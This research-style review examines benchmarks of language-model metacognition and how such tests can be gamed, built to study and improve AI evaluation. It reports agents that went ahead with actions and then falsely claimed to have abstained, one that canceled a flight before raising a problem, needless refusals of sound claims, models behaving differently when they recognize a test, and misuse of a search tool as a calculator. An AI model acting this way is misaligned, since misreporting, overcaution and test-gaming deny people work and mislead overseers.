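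Another score in the benchmark rewards models for keeping their bets and hedging the same when a prompt adds pressure, such as a claim that leading experts agree on an answer. Every model scored at least 0.937 out of 1. But a model could get a perfect score for its bets by betting 7 points on every question.

### When models know their weak subjects and go ahead anyway

*MIRROR* also tests how 16 models use information about themselves. Wang first finds the subjects in which each model is least accurate, then gives the model tasks that combine two subjects and lets it answer, use a tool or defer. The main measure is the share of task components in weak subjects that the model answers incorrectly instead of using a tool or deferring.

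This confident failure rate was 60.0% with no extra information and 60.5% when the prompt included the model's own scores by subject. Telling the model to act on the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when an outside program used the scores to decide which tasks the model could handle.

The last drop is less impressive than it looks because the measure counts only failures in weak subjects, so a program that takes those subjects away from the model will lower it almost by definition. The program also has a drawback, which is that the model would have got 38.7% of the handed-over tasks right.

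The models' failure to use their own scores is more informative. The prompt directly stated their weak subjects, but they behaved much as before. A low behavioral score can therefore come from poor control even when the relevant knowledge is in the prompt. A researcher who wants to measure monitoring alone would have to test it separately.

In a pilot, twenty people had a confident failure rate of zero, compared with 38.7% for the best model. Wang reports that they had also performed near the maximum on the earlier questions. If the tasks were just as easy for them, they had few chances to fail, so their result is weak evidence about their metacognition.

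### Changing one's mind under pressure

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model revises its beliefs, rather than when it opts out. The model analyzes a problem, such as a medical case or a piece of code, and gives its confidence in five claims. It reviews its analysis using a checklist. It then sees eight analyses by other models and a summary of the majority view on each claim, and may revise its views again. Of the 130 problems, 100 have no single right answer.

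Several controls are meant to prevent easy tricks. The other analysts are anonymous, so a model can't defer to a famous name. Judges found that the majority was wrong on 43 of the 650 claims, and the scoring rewards models for resisting the majority on those claims. Three language models from different families judge the written reasoning, and none judges a model from its own family. They are instructed to penalize generic humility and caveats that add nothing.

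These controls address some weaknesses but leave gaps. On the other 607 claims, the majority's direction still counts as correct, so a model that habitually leans toward the majority would usually move in the right direction. In a test on five models, the checklist raised the share of claims they revised from 37% to 96%. When a prompt leads a model to revise nearly everything, the revisions may show obedience more than doubt. Abtahi and colleagues accept that they measure reconsideration on request, and that a model might not reconsider unprompted.

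Their headline result, from 35 models, is that evaluation (judging the quality of reasoning) improves with model size while control (adjusting one's reasoning and resisting unjustified pressure) doesn't. Their own scores don't support this:

| | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N 4B | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 |
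| Gemma 4 31B | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

In the Gemma family, evaluation and control both rise up to the 27B model and then fall. From GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, evaluation rises by 21 points and control by 20. The judges also scored both abilities from written reasoning. A single factor explains 80% of the variation between models in the judges' scores, and that factor could easily be writing quality.

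Most of the benchmark's scores for reflective updating and social robustness come from fixed rules applied to changes in confidence. The GPT models don't improve steadily on either measure. Nano scores 54.2 and 60.1, while GPT-5.4 scores 53.7 and 57.2. But their scores for written reasoning rise from 55.9 to 70.6. So within this family, the newer and larger models are better at explaining their beliefs but not at revising them. The pattern is less clear for Gemma, where the 12B model beats the 9B model on all three measures.

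The overall ranking depends mostly on the score for written reasoning. Among the 34 models that finished every problem, that score spans 36 points, compared with about 10 for reflective updating and 9 for social robustness. The best way for a developer to raise a model's rank on this behavioral benchmark would therefore be to improve how it writes.

Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation was the weakest ability for all 35 models. Because they all share this weakness, it may simply reflect stricter judging on that part of the scale.

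A follow-up with 11 models gives better evidence because it changes one cue at a time. It reversed the figures for how many analysts agreed but left the analysts' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, while Mistral Small 3.1's score shifted by 11.6 points, which suggests that it had been relying on the figures. The models' stated reasons predicted these shifts quite well. Models that had justified their revisions by citing the majority, rather than particular arguments, tended to be the ones whose scores shifted, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The result is tentative with only 11 models, but it counts against dismissing verbal evidence altogether.

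### A choice can become a target too

For a language model, an action in these tests is also text. Writing "BET: 7" is hardly different from writing "confidence: 70%", and a developer can reward either one. Yang and colleagues have trained models to delegate. A model rewarded for opting out may stop answering altogether.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest using some of their rule-based measures as training rewards, including whether a model resists a wrong majority and revises in proportion to the evidence. This might improve reasoning, but it might also teach a model to lower its confidence by one step on whichever claim the analysts dispute most, regardless of their arguments. Wang expects a similar problem if companies use *MIRROR* scores to decide which tasks a model may handle, because models could learn to game those decisions. Proposed defenses include keeping test items hidden and replacing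 the questions regularly.

Points in a prompt also differ from the rewards in animal experiments, where a monkey that bets badly loses something it wants. The points exist only in the text, unless the model's developer uses them in training. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted when Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty, so a model may not treat the penalty as a real loss.

An announced bet is also easy to recognize as a test. The *MIRROR* prompts state the points for each outcome and require an exact format, and the Delegate Game opens with 50 exam questions and an imaginary teammate. Ackerman chose an unfamiliar setup so that models couldn't rely on memorized ways of talking about themselves, but the unfamiliarity may also make the test more obvious. Leaving the outcomes unannounced could avoid this problem.

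### What agreement between channels can show

Checking whether the channels agree makes some kinds of gaming harder. If a developer trains a model to give lower confidence ratings, the model's ratings may improve while its bets, skips and delegations stay the same. A researcher who compares all five channels could notice this mismatch, which would be missed by looking only at the ratings.

A single shared habit can still make all the channels agree perfectly. Suppose 50 of 100 questions look easy and 50 look hard, and a model goes only by appearances. On every hard-looking question, it bets low, skips, prefers an easier alternative, searches the web and hedges. On every easy-looking question, it does the opposite, so all ten correlations between pairs of these five channels are 1.

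All five channels measure the same guess about difficulty. If the model gets 40 of the easy-looking questions and 20 of the hard-looking ones right, each channel has a respectable AUROC of about 0.71, even though it is at chance within either group.

A researcher can test whether a model has information about itself by comparing it with other models of similar accuracy. For each question and channel, the researcher subtracts the other models' average response from the tested model's response. If the others bet 8 on a question and this model bets 3, the difference is −5. The subtraction mostly removes any sense of difficulty that all the models share. If the differences agree across channels and predict which questions this model gets wrong, it probably has some information about itself.

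The test has to check whether a model's choices predict its errors. A model that had learned to distrust itself on chemistry would bet low, skip and delegate on chemistry questions even if it was good at chemistry, so it would differ from other models in the same way in every channel. Training on all the channels together could also make them agree, so the test would be more convincing if it included at least one channel the developer had never seen.

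## Can hidden consequences keep a metacognition test honest?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to ship 40 water pumps. The agent looks up the weight of a pump in a scanned catalog, where the second digit is smudged. It reads 13 kilograms, but the figure could be 18. It can take an extra step to check the supplier's website, or it can carry on. At 13 kilograms each, the pumps weigh 520 kilograms and fit in a van with a limit of 600, so the agent books the van, prints the labels and tells the customer when to expect the pumps. But if each pump weighs 18 kilograms, the load is 720 kilograms, and the warehouse turns the van away.

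The rejected van is a held-out consequence, an effect of the model's confidence or caution that counts in the assessment but that nobody told the model about or used to train it. The model should still be able to foresee it. Any shipping clerk knows that an overloaded van can't leave, so the test is fair even if the prompt never mentions a penalty. If the failure depended on something the model couldn't have known, the test would mostly measure luck.

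A single shipment doesn't show much, because an agent can be sensibly confident and still be wrong. Suppose there are 100 shipments. The weight is clear on 80, and the agent misreads 2 of those. It is smudged on the other 20, and the agent misreads 8 of those. The agent loses 1 point for each check and 10 points for each rejected van.

| What the agent checks | Checks | Rejected vans | Total cost |
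|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Smudged weights only | 20 | 2 | 40 |

An agent that checks everything does as badly as one that checks nothing, so it can't do well just by being suspicious. But it has to guess how bad a wasted minute is compared with a rejected van, because the prompt doesn't include this. The designer should therefore choose penalties that roughly match the consequences in the real job.

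### Asking for a confidence rating instead

An examiner could stop the agent after it reads the catalog and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that a pump weighs 13 kilograms. This takes much less work, and a rating gives more information than whether a van leaves. But the question draws attention to the figure that the agent was supposed to doubt without being prompted. An agent that would have copied "13" without hesitation might now look again and report 60%. The request for a percentage also looks like a test, and a developer can easily reward the answer in training.

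A researcher can use both measures by copying the conversation just after the agent books the van and asking for the confidence rating only in the copy, so that the question can't affect the booking. An agent that reports low confidence but didn't check probably has a problem with control, while one that reports high confidence in a figure it misread has a problem with monitoring.

Hiding the consequence doesn't remove surface cues. A program that checks every blurred number would also get a total cost of 40, even with no information about its own reading accuracy. The test needs some clear numbers that the model being tested tends to misread, and some blurred ones that it reads well.

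### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that comes fairly close to this design. It gives agents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces, with tools for jobs such as sending email, deleting files and making payments. As with matched question pairs, the two tasks in each pair differ in one respect, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other.

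There are eight kinds of reason for the agent to hold back. It can detect five of them before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting constraints, high stakes or no suitable tool. The other three appear only as it works: a tool fails, a risk emerges, or two sources conflict, as when a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 and the official registry lists it as 2025.

For tasks that change something, software checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent declined or asked for clarification in its final message. As with matched questions, an agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right.

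| | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models have nearly the same score for different reasons. If we treat every failure to act as an abstention, d', which measures how well a model tells the two versions apart, is about 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5 for Opus 4.7. So Opus seems to hold back more often because it is more cautious, not because it is better at telling them apart. But some of its failures to act may be failures at the task, which would make its d' too low.

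Checking the record of actions catches failures that would be missed by reading only what the agents said. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it went ahead and then claimed to have abstained. In tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the agents missed the sign or noticed it and carried on.

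Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely separate from the ability to complete tasks. They base this partly on paired results within each model, where success at acting and success at holding back had an average correlation of −0.10. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some scenarios may make agents more likely to act in both versions, which would lower the correlation regardless of the agents' abilities. Their comparison of model generations is more persuasive. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back.

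AgentAbstain still lacks the delayed failure in the pump example. Its score depends only on whether the agent acted, not on what happens afterwards. Every problem is in place before the agent starts, and none builds up slowly. Most of the tasks also test whether the agent recognizes a flawed request or situation, whereas the pump agent has to doubt its own reading. As Wagner found with questions, a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

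### Fresh questions and private ones

Developers can't train on questions that don't exist yet, and the AgentAbstain project includes a program that generates new workplaces and task pairs. The program starts from instructions in eight existing agent benchmarks, writes a task that the agent should complete, and changes one thing to create a version that the agent shouldn't complete. It runs the first version to confirm that it works, and a model from another family looks for reasons why acting might be right in the second. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94, 96 and 98 of them as well designed.

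This should stop a model from succeeding by memorizing particular tasks. It protects less against learning the pattern, because new tasks from the same program still involve the same eight kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues have also published their code, so developers can use it to generate as much training material as they like. New tasks may also be easier or harder than old ones, which would make scores from different months difficult to compare.

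A private test avoids that last problem by keeping the same questions. But testing a company's model through its online service requires sending the company the questions. A contract can forbid the company to keep them or train on them, though an outsider would find compliance hard to verify.

Even if the questions never leak, the design usually becomes public. Researchers publish their methods, other people discuss them, and the discussions end up in training data. A model could then learn that a smudged number in a shipping task is probably a trap. This is plausible because Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues raised models' safety scores by training them on documents about how evaluations work. Researchers could keep the design secret too, but then nobody else could check whether the test measures what they claim.

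### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A developer can also optimize a hidden score without seeing the questions. Suppose it saves many versions of a model (called checkpoints) during training, sends them all to an outside examiner and releases the one with the best score. The developer has then used the test to choose the model, even though no version was trained on it.

This is an example of regressional Goodhart, and the effect grows with the number of checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints' true scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is about what AgentAbstain's margin of error of 5.5 points implies. If both are normally distributed and the noise is independent for each checkpoint, the winner can be expected to do as follows:

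| Checkpoints tested | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 56.4% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 58.6% | 52.9% |

With 100 checkpoints, the winner appears 8.6 points better than average, but only about a third of that lead is real. The exaggeration would probably be smaller if the checkpoints were very similar and answered the same questions, because they would share some of the same luck.

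A study by Kaplan shows how a result chosen for its size can shrink when retested. In a preliminary run, a model trained on harmful medical advice gave answers that declined extra power or resources about 18 percentage points less often. Kaplan chose this trait for further study because the drop was large, then wrote new questions and found a drop of 12 points. The two results are compatible because the first estimate was very imprecise, but Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is expected when a result is selected for its size.

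Developers can correct for the effect of selection by testing the chosen checkpoint again on questions that played no part in the choice. The second score is a fair estimate as long as they report it whatever it is. If they reject the checkpoint and submit another, the second test has become part of the selection too.

Retesting removes the benefit of luck but not of a shortcut that works on both tests. If one checkpoint is better than the others at recognizing exam questions and answers them more carefully, it will get the top score on the first test and do well on the second. To catch this, the second test has to look different from the first.

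### Questions from real use

A test built from real conversations looks like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted different kinds of bad behavior in these replies and used the rates to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, they compared the predictions with its actual behavior. Evaluation awareness in the replayed conversations was close to its level in ordinary use and much lower than in traditional tests.

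For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. In a wider comparison across releases, they examined 13 cases in which the rate of some behavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases using replayed conversations, and in 7 using a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

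The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web but uses the search tool as a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

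To test metacognition this way, a researcher would need to know which replies were right. A user who asks whether two drugs interact doesn't supply the answer, so an expert has to work it out before anyone can say whether the model should have expressed doubt. If the original user came back to report that some advice had failed, the report was about the old model's advice, and the new model may have given different advice. Replaying conversations helps with evaluation awareness, but it doesn't provide the delayed failure that the pump example relies on.

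### Making a model act as if nobody is testing it

Another option is to keep the test questions and change the model's hidden states while it answers them. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. According to Kaplan, they then adjusted the model's hidden states, and it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

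This result is encouraging, but Hua and colleagues had deliberately trained the difference into the model, so they knew what behavior to expect from it with users. With an ordinary model, a researcher wouldn't know whether steering had revealed its usual behavior or produced something new.

Heidari and colleagues built their steering direction from the same prompts Hua and colleagues used. When they steered models toward the "real user" side, remarks about being tested didn't consistently become less common. This is weak evidence against the method, since the models hardly ever made such remarks without steering. The side effects are more worrying, because strong steering degraded the models' output, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

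Steering could spoil a metacognition test especially easily. If a model declines fewer questions when steered to treat the test as real, it might be showing how it treats real users, or the steering might have damaged its ability to notice uncertainty. To tell which, the researcher could steer the model equally strongly in a random direction, and also apply the original steering while it answers real users' questions. The random steering should have little effect on how often the model declines. Neither should the original steering on real users' questions, because the model already treats those as real. The model should also remain as accurate as before. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

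### Measuring awareness along with the trait

Kaplan's October 2026 study more modestly measures how test-like the questions look and checks whether this affects the results. Kaplan developed an instrument for detecting changes in a model's disposition, or stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts human oversight. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and ran every model twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. On questions about self-interest, two runs of the same model differed by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

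Two other models rated how likely each question was to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. As mentioned earlier, answers to the questions rated most test-like changed no less than answers to the others after the harmful training.

Remarks about being tested didn't track the change either. They appeared in 11% to 15% of the reasoning from the original model and the versions trained on medical advice. When Kaplan instead put 100 examples of harmful advice in the original model's prompt, the figure rose to 75%, but the model's answers on self-interest hardly changed.

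These results are less reassuring because nearly all the questions looked like tests, so the comparison can't show how the model would behave if none did. Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison. He acknowledges that the study measures evaluation awareness without removing it, and that it doesn't address a model that hides a change on purpose.

The study also found that a change in a model can stay hidden when the model reasons before answering, which may have nothing to do with recognizing tests. When three quarters of the training examples were harmful, the model's score on self-interest fell by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, but by 30.4 points with reasoning off. A humility test run with reasoning on therefore may not hold for a cheaper service that turns reasoning off.

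Kaplan's preliminary run included questions on whether a model discloses its limits and avoids inventing references. It had only about 25 questions for each trait, too few to detect anything but a large change, and the main experiments left this trait out.

### Setting a limit on false refusals in advance

Researchers can also make a test harder to game by deciding beforehand how much needless caution they will accept. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence doesn't support. Before seeing the main results, Yin wrote down that the model could wrongly refuse at most 10% of sound claims.

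The test prompts told the model to act on an analysis and didn't invite it to question the evidence. When the analysis was flawed, the model correctly refused 25% of the time before training and 100% afterwards, with 40 responses rated at each stage. It wrongly refused 3 of 281 sound claims (1.1%), well within the limit.

The limit matters because of what happened with a comparison model, which Yin trained on the same answers but attached to the wrong claims. The model then refused 91.1% of the sound claims. An automatic judge still rated 56.2% of its responses to flawed analyses as correct, while other models that rated them without knowing which version had written them accepted only 5%.

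The trained model's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The 40 responses came from only eight task templates, from the same families of tasks as the training examples. Yin didn't document whether any test items also appeared in training, apart from five sound claims known to be new. The 1.1% comes from an automatic judge, a kind of scoring Yin calls untrustworthy on this material, and the raters rechecked only 18 of the 281 responses. Yin chose the limit before seeing the results but added the test of sound claims a few days later, and no outside party holds a record of the original plan.

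A limit also has to suit the setting. If only 5 in 100 claims in ordinary use are unsupported, a model at the 10% limit will make almost two needless refusals for every warranted one. Once developers know the limit, they can train a model to keep its refusals just under it, so the test results should still include the actual rate.

### How realistic should the test be?

AgentAbstain's simulated tools always give the same response to the same action, so other researchers can rerun a test and look for mistakes. But real workplaces change while an agent is working. Another employee might edit the catalog after the agent reads it, leaving the agent with an outdated figure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully carry over to real workplaces.

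OpenAI's replayed conversations are more realistic, but few people can repeat the experiment because the conversations are private and OpenAI can't simply publish them. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the sample doesn't represent all use of ChatGPT.

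Public conversations are a compromise. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users had agreed to share. They generated new replies with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of bad behavior with those in real use. The predicted rates were usually of the right order of magnitude, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

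One of the behaviors they tracked, concealed uncertainty, is close to what a metacognition test should measure. But it belongs to a group of six behaviors, mostly related to agents' work, for which predictions based on WildChat were much worse than for the rest. The predictions for concealed uncertainty also became about three times less accurate when the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see either. WildChat is also public, so models may have trained on it.

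The cost of a test depends partly on how rare the failure is. Sheahan and Carroll needed a very large sample because some of the behaviors occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Overconfident answers are far more common, so a few thousand conversations might be enough to measure them. Most of the money would then go to experts who decide the right answers. Detecting smaller changes also raises the cost, because halving the smallest change a test can detect takes about four times as many questions.

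A fixed public test with simulated tools is probably good enough for comparing models, and anyone can check it. Claims about how a model treats its users need evidence from conditions much closer to real use. It would be sensible to run the public test on every model, then have an independent examiner give the finalists a smaller private test based on real work, with unannounced consequences. The examiner could publish the scores, error rates and retired questions without revealing anyone's conversations. If a model did much better on the public test than on a private one of similar difficulty, users would have good reason to distrust the public score.
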